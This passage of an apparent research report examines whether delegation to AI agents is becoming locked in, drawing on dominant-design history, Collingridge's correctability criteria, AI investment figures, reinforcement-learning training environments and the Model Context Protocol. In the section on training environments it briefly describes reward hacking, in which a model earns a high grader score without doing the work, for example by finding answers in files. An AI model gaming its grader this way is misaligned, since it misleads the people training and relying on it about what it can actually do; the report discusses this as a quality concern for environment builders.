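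The end of a formative phase can also come too late to serve as a warning. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) cites a history of the car industry in which the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electric motors by 1902. That was nine years before cars reached 2.5% of American households. A foundation that waited for the 2.5% mark before supporting electric cars would have acted after they had already lost.

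Twenty-two years from launch is too long a formative phase to assume for agents. Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that formative phases were getting shorter, but nearly all of the technologies they studied were machines that had to be manufactured and installed. Contests in computing have been quicker. History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A* describes one between the data PBX, a central switch that connected terminals to computers, and the local area network. It began in 1982, and the local area network had won by 1986. Data PBX sales still rose from $45 million to $119 million in the first two years, so rapid growth in the use of agents does not mean that they have won.

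The reasons some technologies formed slowly may apply to AI better than the durations do. Formation took 17 years on average for technologies that fitted into existing infrastructure and habits, and 31 years for those that didn't. The groups had only five and six members, Bento and Wilson sorted them by judgement, and the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. Still, it makes sense that a product becomes established faster when it doesn't need new infrastructure, such as roads. AI agents run on computers that firms already own, so they may become established as products very quickly, while the laws and job descriptions around them may take years.

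To apply the 2.5% mark, someone also has to decide who the potential adopters are. Agents may have passed it long ago if they are meant for the world's software developers, but they are much further from it if they are meant for everyone with a job. Bento and Wilson's method also relies partly on knowing how far a technology eventually spread, and they warn that it cannot be used to judge technologies that are still developing.

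### A majority held for four years

In 1990, Anderson and Tushman proposed a rule for recognising a dominant design, the version of a product that most of an industry settles on. A design, or a narrow range of similar designs, is dominant if it wins more than 50% of new sales or installations and keeps a 50% share for at least four years. They applied the rule to cement, glass and minicomputers, using cement records that went back to 1888. Unless patents interfered, a single standard generally emerged after a technical breakthrough. That standard was never the original breakthrough version, and it lagged behind the best technology available. If AI follows the same pattern, the agents of 2026 will probably not last in their current form, even if people continue to delegate tasks to AI.

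The share of new sales is a better measure of lock-in than the share of all adopters to date because it shows the change much sooner. In the invented example of Arthur's model, the market locks in after 961 adopters, when the winner has only about 52% of them. From then on, the winner gets every new adopter.

The four-year requirement is meant to rule out a temporary lead, but it also delays the answer. If agents took more than half of new sales from January 2026, nobody could confirm their dominance before the end of 2029. Anderson and Tushman accept this delay because they hold that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. A shorter test would give an earlier answer but produce more false positives. For AI, it might be better to count product generations than years, and ask whether agents kept their majority through, say, three major releases by competing companies.

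Murmann and Frenken show that whether a design counts as dominant also depends on how narrowly one defines it. The combustion engine was dominant by 1902, and the V-8, a type of combustion engine, by the 1930s. Suppose 60% of new AI products for accountants are agents, and half of those wait for a person's approval before anything takes effect. Agents as a whole then pass the 50% threshold, but agents that work without approval make up only 30% of new products. Anyone who uses the rule has to say beforehand which of the two counts as the paradigm.

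Passing the test doesn't prove lock-in. Murmann and Frenken list studies that used a different measure of dominance and found that one aircraft design was dominant from 1933 to 1942 and one motorcycle design from 1937 to 1949. Designs then became more varied again as people found more uses for both products. Agents could similarly dominate office work for a decade and then lose that position if people came to want AI for other things.

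### Collingridge's tests of a correctable technology

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wanted to know how a society could avoid getting stuck in the first place. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and by the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Since he thought prediction hopeless, he advised choosing technologies that people could correct later. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out his criteria:

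- **Corrigibility:** people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and put it right at little expense.
- **Controllability:** people can redirect the technology in good time and at a low control cost, which is the cost of applying the remedy.
- **Flexibility:** other options remain available, so that nobody depends on a single technology.
- **Insensitivity to error:** a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result.

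He also named four warning signs: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He tested them on cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Judged by these signs, an agent looks easy to correct, at least for its user. The food bank can set one up in an afternoon, pay by the month and connect it to accounting software it already has. The data centre that runs the agent shows most of the warning signs, but it could run an augmentation tool just as well.

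These signs don't show the loss of skill. The manager may not discover that she can no longer prepare a budget until the agent fails, perhaps years after she made the mistake of relying on it. Her choice therefore does badly on corrigibility, even though the software is easy to cancel. A firm could test for this loss by switching its agents off for a week every year and recording how much work its staff still finish, how many errors they make and what outside help they need. The test would give an estimate of the control cost in money and reveal the mistake sooner.

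Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can measure the cost of keeping a technology correctable while it is new. In 1908, for example, people who did not foresee air pollution from cars could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Without such estimates, a developer can't tell which path is the most correctable or how much to spend on keeping it so. The objection has less force when measuring how hard it is to stop using AI agents, because a firm can measure the cost of working without them in a trial week, even if their harms are unknown. It still applies when the firm decides whether to pay to keep its human bookkeeper, because that decision depends on how likely and how serious the agent's mistakes are. Croy recommends only that some of the options under development be correctable, which a funder could act on.

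Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations as a precaution. Consumers adjusted by using more electricity, which seemed to prove the planners right. Forecasts of demand for AI agents could come true the same way if companies build to meet the predicted demand and then have to find customers. A correct forecast would therefore not show that people had wanted agents all along.

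### The cases that nobody writes up

Bento and Wilson studied 16 technologies, all of which reached the mass market, and they acknowledge that researchers should also examine innovations that failed to spread. The 22-year average for these successful technologies doesn't indicate how likely a new technology is to succeed, which is what a funder of augmentation tools would most like to know. Failure can also be hard to recognise at the time. Inventors had working wind turbines and electric bicycles by the 1890s, but series production began only in the 1970s, so a historian writing in 1950 could reasonably have counted both as failures.

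Researchers who study lock-in are more likely to examine a standard that lasted than one that nearly took over and then lost its position. As an invented example, suppose 40 designs held a majority for four years, and 20 stayed dominant while 20 lost their position within a decade. If historians wrote about 18 of the survivors and only two of the others, a reader would conclude that a four-year majority lasts 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. A funder who relied on those histories would give up on too many contests that were still open.

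Hindsight also distorts the dates. Car buyers in 1902 may have seen three kinds of car still competing, but that year is easy to pick as the turning point now that we know the combustion engine won. Erickson's scores are more trustworthy here because they date from 2015, before coal lost its lead, and so could turn out to be wrong.

Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing their cases before they know the outcomes. They might take every type of software that won half of new sales in its market in a given year and follow each for a decade. For agents, they could publish their criteria for lock-in now, such as a control cost above a stated sum in most firms that run a trial week. They could also commit to reporting the results, whatever they are.

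## Investment records: data centres, agent companies and training environments

Most of the money spent on AI has bought assets with more than one use. A coal plant, by contrast, can do little except burn coal, so the cost of closing one early is a fair measure of the cost of leaving coal. How much AI spending ties the industry to agents depends on what each asset would still be worth if people stopped delegating and did their own work with AI tools instead. By that test, the largest investments are only loosely tied to agents, and the most closely tied ones are small and lose their value quickly.

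### Three trillion dollars with several uses

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, according to an October 2026 Bloomberg count summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Future leases, some running for 30 years, make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders $1.9 trillion.

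The total is a loose measure even of data centre investment, because companies report their commitments differently and some of the money is for other things, such as content. A good part of it also runs out soon. About a quarter of Alphabet's $811 billion in commitments at the end of June was short-term, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). Records of money already spent are imprecise too, because company filings don't separate AI data centres from others, or agents from chat. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* uses these filings to add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and gets $376 billion for 2025 and $497 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

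The same buildings and chips can run all three paradigms, and uses other than agents are already very large. In its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google reported over a billion monthly users for AI Mode, which answers search queries, and 950 million for its Gemini app. Most of those people are probably asking questions, though Google is adding agents to its search engine too. The move to agents also doesn't seem to require very specialised hardware. The chipmaker AMD argues in *Why is everyone talking about CPUs and agentic AI* that agents raise demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. AMD sells CPUs, so it has an interest in this claim, but if it is true, the shift to agents is adding the kind of equipment that is easiest to reuse for something else.

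### Would the data centres pay without agents?

A data centre that could run augmentation tools keeps its value only if enough people would pay to run them. In *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Schneider expects the use of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 as people and firms take up agents. An agent sends a model one request after another, so a job can take 10, 20 or 50 times as many tokens as a question to a chatbot. Schneider says the industry would already have ample capacity if it had only chatbots to serve, which gives some reason to doubt that enough people would pay for augmentation tools.

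Falling costs make the argument stronger. Schneider estimates that the cost of processing a token falls by 60% to 70% a year, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that the number of requests to language models will grow by 40% a year. If both rates held until 2030 and nobody used agents, there would be nearly four times as many requests as in 2026, but each would cost only 1% to 3% as much to answer. Serving them all would cost 3% to 10% of what it costs in 2026. Companies that have signed 30-year leases need customers who use far more computing than those requests would require.

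Those customers could be users of augmentation tools, since tokens measure how much computing a model does, not who makes the decisions. A tool for the food bank could test each figure the manager enters against ten years of records, calculate 500 versions of the budget and show her the three that differ most. That might take as many tokens as an agent would need to write the budget on its own. But the manager can use the tool only while she is working, whereas agents can run overnight and several at once. An economy of augmentation tools would therefore probably need less computing than an economy of agents, though much more than an economy of chatbots.

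Schneider's forecast is also less reliable than its precise figures make it seem, because Goldman Sachs calculated the token counts from simulations of a few common uses, such as booking travel and answering call-centre calls. Goldman Sachs expects only 12% of knowledge workers to be using agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040, which would leave most office work undelegated for over a decade.

Data centres don't physically commit anyone to agents, but they give some very large companies a reason to promote whatever uses the most computing. This could affect which products they advertise and which laws they lobby for. Stanciuc notes a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. If it doesn't, challengers to agents would not necessarily suffer, because owners of idle data centres would have to sell computing cheaply, including to makers of augmentation tools.

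The share of expected revenue that depends on agents would be more informative than the $3 trillion figure. The best place to look for it may be the AI labs that rent the computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has commitments of roughly $800 billion. Adding this to the $3 trillion could count the same data centres twice, because a cloud company may be building the ones that Anthropic has promised to rent. While Alphabet could pay for its data centres out of search advertising for a while, Anthropic has to pay for its computing mainly by selling the use of its models. A forecast of Anthropic's revenue by product would therefore show fairly directly how much it needs people to delegate.

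### Money for agent companies

The available venture capital totals are for AI as a whole, although start-ups should be easier to sort than data centres because each usually sells one product. AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American start-ups in the first nine months of 2026, or about $427 billion, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI divides private AI funding worldwide into categories such as foundation models, chips and data centres, enterprise and developer tools, and robotics, but it has no separate category for agents. An accounting agent and an accounting tool that leaves the work to the accountant would presumably both count as enterprise tools.

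A few huge deals also dominate the totals. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of American venture money in the first half of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Some of the largest recipients are labs whose models are used for chat, augmentation tools and agents. Worldwide private funding for AI fell from $242 billion in the first quarter, which was more than in all of 2025, to $102 billion in the third. The drop could mean that investors were losing interest, or only that fewer giant labs happened to be raising money that summer.

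Someone could produce the missing figure in a few weeks by listing the 200 largest AI funding rounds of the year and recording what each company sells. Counting companies as well as dollars would keep a handful of labs from dominating the result. It would also show how many well-funded companies sell augmentation tools, and so whether the commercial sponsors that Liebowitz and Margolis expect have appeared.

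Even then, the figure would measure investors' hopes, which can change. Dina reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 were reselling at a 59.1% discount. When an agent start-up fails, its programmers find other jobs, and the connections it built to accounting software would also work for an augmentation tool.

### How a model practises office work

Reinforcement-learning environments are a better candidate for an investment that is specific to agents, because most of them exist to teach a model to finish tasks. Barber and Denain studied the market for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026. They spoke or wrote to 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. One of their examples is making a pivot table, a summary that groups the rows of a spreadsheet, to show a company's revenue by region. The training goes like this:

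1. The lab buys or builds an environment, here an imitation of Excel. It determines what the model can do, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula, and what happens when it does.
2. The model receives a task, which consists of a written instruction and a grader. The instruction is to build the pivot table from a sheet of raw data.
3. The model attempts the task many times, say 64.
4. The grader, usually a program, compares each finished table with a correct one and gives it a score.
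5. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.

If two of the 64 attempts succeed, the software can compare them with the 62 that failed. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, the model learns nothing because there is nothing to compare. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a lab might drop the task for harder ones.

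Their greatest worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in the files. Builders revise a grader many times to prevent this. But even a flawless grader in this example would check only the table, not whether anyone had learned or reconsidered anything.

### Prices, and a market nobody has measured

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

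| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program | up to about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Computing used to train a model on one task | about $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Labs will pay for quality because a badly made $200 task can waste $2,400 of computing. For the industry as a whole, computing costs far more than environments do. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The largest sum mentioned for environments is the $1 billion or more that Anthropic discussed spending over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information.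 That would be about 5% of OpenAI's projected computing bill, though this compares two different companies.

Anthropic may have spent much less than it discussed. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was spending on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from outside vendors, and would probably spend three to five times as much in 2026. The estimate excludes environments built by Anthropic's own staff. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, Anthropic would spend $60 million to $450 million in 2026. Wing invests in a company that sells environments, so it has an interest in making the market look large, yet its estimate is lower than the amount Anthropic discussed.

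Newer evidence suggests that the market has grown since then. Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, told Fortune that its annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures, or around $50 million. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, also reports that the company's customers include four of the five leading American closed-model labs. Split evenly among those four, the revenue would be about $12 million per lab. A lab that paid a dozen suppliers that much would spend roughly $150 million a year, within the range implied by Wing's forecast, though most suppliers are probably smaller than Halluminate.

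Investors have backed several companies of this kind in 2026:

| Company | What it simulates | Funding announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Workplaces for training agents | $43 million in March |
| Bespoke Labs | Whole firms, with code, support tickets, email and Slack messages | $40 million in July, including an earlier round |
| Halluminate | Financial work, such as examining a company before buying it | $30 million in October |
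| Plato | Customer support, finance, accounting, personnel and healthcare administration | $16 million in October |

Mercor, a larger supplier of training data, agreed to buy Deeptune four months after its funding round. Individual employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the investors in Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

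The four sums add up to $129 million, about 0.03% of what American AI start-ups raised in nine months. But Stanciuc mentions that micro1, another training company, intends to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments. Scale AI, long one of the main suppliers of training data, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments. Scale's customers may no longer be typical, though. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Meta has absorbed most of the company and that several other labs have mostly stopped using it.

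Industry-wide totals for training environments are scarce because suppliers and labs keep their contracts private and published figures combine environments with older kinds of work. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

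### How fast the stock loses its value

Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. The added complexity might be longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files. One of the company's test tasks already involves 160 documents, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. At that rate, an environment built in December 2026 would have to be 8 to 16 times as complex as one built in December 2024.

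If the value of an old environment halves each time the required complexity doubles, it loses 65% to 75% of its value in a year. A lab that buys steadily would then never own very much. Its stock stops growing once new purchases only just replace what is lost, which happens when:

value of the stock = yearly spending × halving time in years ÷ 0.69

If a lab spends $100 million a year, everything it has ever bought would be worth $72 million if the value of its purchases halves every six months, and $96 million if it halves every eight months. Both figures are less than the lab spends in a year, and a newcomer with a similar budget could catch up in about a year. These purchases lose their value much faster than coal plants, which last for decades.

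Wu has a commercial reason to believe that old environments wear out, because Halluminate sells new ones. Wing VC, which also gains from repeat sales, agrees that one-off environments are soon exhausted. Kourabi and Patel, however, report that OpenAI has bought replicas of hundreds of websites, paying for each one once and reusing it for later models.

Both accounts can be right, because replicas can stay useful longer than their tasks. A replica of Excel is useful for as long as people use Excel, but a task is no longer useful for training once the model can do it. If a lab pays $300,000 for a replica of Slack and $1,000 each for 300 tasks, and after two years the replica still works but the tasks are worthless, its $600,000 investment retains half its value. If the lab instead paid $20,000 for a simple website and the same amount for tasks, its investment retains about 6%. Wu's rate therefore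 fits the tasks better than the replicas. A replica of Excel would also work just as well for training a model to help someone who is using Excel herself.

Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep records of models' earlier attempts at tasks and use them to train later models. A new model could therefore pick up the habit of finishing the job alone from records made in environments that its makers stopped using long before. Removing that habit might mean replacing the records as well as the environments, and nobody outside the labs knows how much the records contribute to training.

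### Skills, suppliers and graders

If environments are worth little after two years, the lasting value must be in the people and methods that keep producing them. Wu describes Halluminate's real asset as its ability to keep producing harder environments. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. An established team therefore has an advantage that a new one could not buy with a year's budget, but much of its skill would transfer to other interaction paradigms. For example, an accountant who can write a realistic task for an agent can also write one in which the model assists an accountant.

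The suppliers look flexible as well. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Such a company will build what its customers order, so if two or three labs asked for environments that train models to help people think, most of the industry could probably switch within months. But relying on so few customers also makes it hard for anyone except a lab to start the change. Anthropic also requires its suppliers to follow particular technical frameworks in most fields, so newcomers have to adapt their work to them.

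Lock-in is most likely to occur in graders. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. A finished spreadsheet is much easier to score than whether a manager has come to understand her budget better. Each year that labs spend improving graders for finished work, they get better at training agents but learn little about how to reward anything else. This resembles the increasing returns in Arthur's model, except that the advantage comes from training rather than from the number of adopters.

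Some suppliers have begun to assess more than the finished product. Plato grades how an agent reached its result, including whether it followed the rules. This still tests the agent's conduct, but the method could be adapted to check whether a model consulted a person before making a choice that was that person's to make.

Skills learned through delegation are also useful for augmentation, so a lab that switched to augmentation would not have to start again from nothing. A model that has practised making pivot tables can also find the mistake in a table that a person has made. Kourabi and Patel note that when OpenAI tested its models on professional tasks, experts who worked with a model finished faster and at lower cost. This is a fair reason to give the investment records less weight, but the usual environments do not train models to judge when to do the work, when to ask and when to leave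 it to the person.

### Environments with a person in them

The share of new environments that include a human partner (a real or simulated person whose decisions affect the outcome) would be a better sign than total spending. In a version for the food bank, a second AI model could play the manager, who knows that the city may cancel its grant but hasn't mentioned it. The model in training would have to help her prepare the budget. The grader would check whether she had allowed for losing the grant and whether she could explain each cut without the model's help.

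Researchers would need two counts of environments: those in which a person takes part, and those in which the score depends on what the person decides, understands or can do afterwards. A person's presence alone isn't enough, because a rise in only the first count might just mean that agents were becoming more polite. Kourabi and Patel, for example, describe simulations in which someone messages the model on Slack halfway through a job to ask for a change. This trains the model to take new instructions, which any good agent has to do. An environment could also use a simulated manager to train a model to get her signature as quickly as possible.

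There seem to be no published figures for either. Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments with several exchanges between a model and a user, but give no share. Scale AI says nearly half of its projects involve environments, but that figure includes environments of any kind.

Cost is one likely reason for a low share. If a real person earning $50 an hour spent an hour on each of 64 attempts, a single round of practice on one task would cost $3,200, more than the $2,400 Mechanize estimates for computing. Simulated people are much cheaper, but a model might learn to satisfy simulated managers in ways that would not help real ones. A simulation also can't show whether a real manager would lose her skills after a year of using the tool. A lab might use simulated people for most training and occasionally check the results with real people.

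At the prices Barber and Denain collected, a first set of ten replicas of office programs at $300,000 each and 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost roughly $13 million. Training on those tasks would cost another $12 million in computing at Mechanize's rate. The tasks might cost more than usual because their graders would be harder to write, and a funder would have to replace the tasks as models improved. A large foundation could still afford this, but it couldn't make a lab use the set, so it would want a lab's agreement before building more than a small sample.

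Measuring the share of environments that reward the user's own understanding or decisions would cost much less. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub of environments, where a researcher could read the instructions and graders for a random sample of 200. If 10 of them rewarded these things, the share on the hub would be 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Labs buy many of their environments under exclusive contracts, so the hub may not resemble what they train on. A survey of suppliers, with a promise to publish only totals, would give a better estimate. Repeating the survey every six months could show a change in what labs want from their models before those models reach the public.

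## Software records: protocols, downloads and compatibility promises

AI labs keep most of their training environments private, but much of the software that connects their models to other programs is public. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anyone can read its specification, count downloads of its code and see how much notice developers get before a feature is removed. Every program that adopts MCP becomes available to every AI application that uses it, so MCP is a likely place to find the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

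### One request, step by step

Suppose the food bank manager asks an AI application how much local businesses gave last year. The figures are in her accounting software, whose maker runs an MCP server, a program that lets AI applications use the software's functions.

1. The application asks the server what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name and a description, such as "search_donations: finds donations by type of donor and date".
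2. The model reads the list and picks a tool.
3. The application sends the server a request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and the details: business donors, January to December.
4. The server runs the search and returns the total.
5. The model uses the total in its answer.

Without a standard, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 programs could take 1,000 separate pieces of software. With MCP it takes 110, one for each application and one for each program.

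### Seven hundred million downloads

MCP's software development kits are ready-made code for building either side of a connection. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), both lead maintainers of MCP, report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that the kits were downloaded more than 90 million times in November 2025 and more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The figures are not very precise. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, while Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, put them at close to 500 million, perhaps because the two counted different kits.

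Use has grown even faster in ChatGPT, where tool calls from users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation gives no starting number, so the total could still be modest. OpenAI was also extending MCP to more of what users do in ChatGPT, which would have raised the count even if their preferences had not changed. A high number of calls also doesn't mean that users are delegating whole jobs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help her prepare for a meeting may trigger separate calls to her calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive, and then do all the thinking herself.

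The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has looked after MCP since December 2025. It listed 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026, with recent additions including the Gates Foundation, Mozilla, the Royal Bank of Canada and NIST, the American standards agency (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its director, Mazin Gilbert, concludes that agents are becoming institutional infrastructure. Membership is weak evidence of that, since an organisation can join to influence a standard it doesn't yet depend on. Unlike Arthur's adopters, the foundation's members also have a place to agree on a change and make it together, which could make it easier to move away from delegation if they ever wanted to.

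### What a download counts

npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, counts a download each time it successfully delivers a package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that this includes deliveries to robots, to mirrors (copies of the registry kept elsewhere) and to build servers, which assemble and test software automatically. A developer's own computer usually keeps a copy of what it has downloaded, so reinstalling the package adds nothing. A build server that starts each job on a blank machine has to fetch everything again. If a team of five runs 40 such builds a day, its members account for five downloads in the first month and its build server for 1,200.

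npm published that explanation in 2014, but Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who exploit the same robots and mirrors to make malicious packages look popular.

Researchers can filter out some automated downloads. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), for example, excludes known bots when counting downloads of Python packages. The filter can't catch everything, because build servers commonly use pip, the same standard installer that people use. In a 30-day example in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, pip accounted for 24.3 million of a testing package's 26.2 million downloads, so discarding all the others would lower the count by only 7%.

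Some downloads come from people who have no interest in MCP. The command-line tool for Angular, a popular framework for building websites, is downloaded about 5 million times a week, and DepScope's *@angular/cli* lists the MCP kit among the packages the tool needs. If each of those downloads also fetched the kit, they would add about 21 million a month, or 3% of the November total. At least one developer objects to the addition. Pkg Stats' *@mlh758/angular-cli-no-mcp* lists a copy of the tool with MCP removed to make it smaller and avoid security flaws.

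If automated downloads made up the same share of the total in both years, real use also rose almost eightfold. But that share may well have risen, because coding agents run builds and tests themselves. The download count could then grow as existing users gave their agents more work, without anyone new adopting MCP.

The number of maintained servers would be a better measure of commitment. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, found 20,359 servers in the whole public registry. Their owners had never updated 59.5% of them, which leaves about 8,200 with at least one update. Some of the servers without updates may be new or may not need any.

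### The July 2026 revision

Until July 2026, an AI application that used a server over the internet often had to open a session first. The server issued an identification number, which every later request had to include, and those requests usually had to go to the same machine. This was a nuisance for companies that spread their traffic over many machines. Now each request includes everything needed to answer it, so any machine can handle it.

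The final specification bears out the main reports of the change. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists sessions and the opening exchange between application and server as removed. It also marks four features for later removal:

- **Roots**, which tells a server which folders to work in.
- **Sampling**, which lets a server use the application's model.
- **Logging**, which sends the application a record of what the server is doing.
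- **Dynamic Client Registration**, one way for an application to register with a server's login system.

Twenty months after MCP's launch, its maintainers could still replace a basic part of the protocol. They acknowledged that migrating would take some work, especially for developers who had relied on session numbers, but they released updated versions of the four main software development kits on the same day. MCP is easier to change than a railway gauge because a few people maintain the code that most developers build on.

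The same revision made future changes slower. Jaiswal (2026) notes in *MCP 2026-07-28* that breaking changes could arrive without warning under the previous specification. Developers had ten weeks to prepare for the change to sessions, from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, fixed on 21 May, to the final version. A core feature must now normally stay for at least 12 months after the maintainers mark it for removal. The maintainers wrote that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm.

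Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* lets maintainers shorten the notice period to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk, and restore a feature they had planned to drop. The policy covers only the core specification, so the owner of an accounting server can withdraw a tool without notice. The official documents conflict on how soon an older connection method called HTTP+SSE can be removed. The release announcement promises a year, while Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) sets the earliest removal at three months after the policy becomes final.

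A longer notice period suggests that a sudden change would now hurt more people. But it may also make each change easier, since developers can plan for it, so the policy alone can't show whether MCP is getting harder to change. The maintainers' decisions when the notice runs out will be better evidence. They can drop Roots, Sampling and Logging from the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. If all three are still there two years later, too many people probably depend on them. HTTP+SSE is an early hint of such dependence, because the project first advised against it in March 2025 and still hadn't removed it 16 months later.

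All of this concerns the MCP standard rather than the paradigm of delegation, since companies could replace every part of MCP and still delegate as before. The July changes mostly helped MCP carry more traffic, which nearly everyone involved wanted. Nobody tried to make delegation less convenient, so the revision can't show how hard that would be.

### The same connection, with or without a person

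An augmentation tool could make the same request for last year's business donations and show the manager the total beside her own forecast. MCP could therefore delay lock-in, as in the earlier example of compatible technologies.

The standard also has two features for involving a person. One, called elicitation, lets a server send the user a question partway through a request. In the project's example, the server sends the question "Delete 3 files?", and the application shows it to the user, then resends the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use elicitation before starting a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. The other feature, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive screen inside the AI application. An accounting company could use it to show the manager her whole budget with a slider for each line, so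 she can see what else changes when she moves one.

Asking for permission doesn't amount to augmentation, because a manager who clicks "yes" to deleting three files is only approving the deletion. Servers can ask questions only while handling a request from the application. If the city cancels the food bank's grant, the accounting server can't use elicitation to alert the manager unless such a request is in progress.

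Other features suit unattended work better. Tasks, an optional extension, lets a server process a request in the background and lets the application check back later. The server decides which requests to handle this way. Amazon Web Services contributed Tasks and promotes it as support for long-running agents. Tasks could also help a person who is waiting, for example, for 500 versions of a budget, but its main use is for jobs that nobody is watching.

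One argument for MCP leans the same way. In *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, Rafael Granados complains that when a model has no tools, the user becomes its "hands" and carries out its suggestions one by one. The complaint is fair for tasks like opening calendars and filing tickets, but less convincing for work where people learn what is going on by doing the steps themselves. An augmentation tool would have to distinguish between the two.

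MCP therefore makes delegation slightly easier than the alternatives, but it rules little out. Much depends on how each tool is described. Lane points out that a tool's description is part of the text that determines whether and how a model uses it, and 58,937 of the 61,097 tools Lane catalogued have one. "Changes a budget line" and "Changes a budget line, after showing the user which other lines depend on it" could produce quite different behaviour, and a server's owner could switch from one to the other in a minute. A model trained only to finish the job might ignore the second version, which is one reason training matters more than the protocol.

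A researcher could search the code of public MCP servers for elicitation and MCP Apps to find out whether developers use the protocol's options for involving people. Lane has already examined 369 code collections for servers that companies built for their own products, which would be a good sample. If only 2% used either feature, MCP would be neutral in its specification but mostly not in practice.

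### Interfaces that alternatives need

AI companies would create a more serious obstacle if they withdrew something that augmentation tools need. Most of these tools would rely on an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use a company's models.

In the most relevant withdrawal so far, OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train its models further on their own examples. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. A challenger might have used it to teach a model to question the manager's assumptions instead of filling in her table. The remaining options are written instructions or training a model that anyone can download, and the second takes more skill and computing power.

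Co-writing has also become more awkward. OpenAI's older completion models continued whatever text they received, which suits a tool where the writer can take over at any word. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for several of these models. Anthropic used to offer a similar feature, prefill, which let a developer write the start of an answer for the model to continue. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax says Anthropic removed prefill from a new model with no notice period, and offers a workaround that turns the opening words into an instruction.

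Several changes to Anthropic's newer models could also inconvenience the maker of an augmentation tool:

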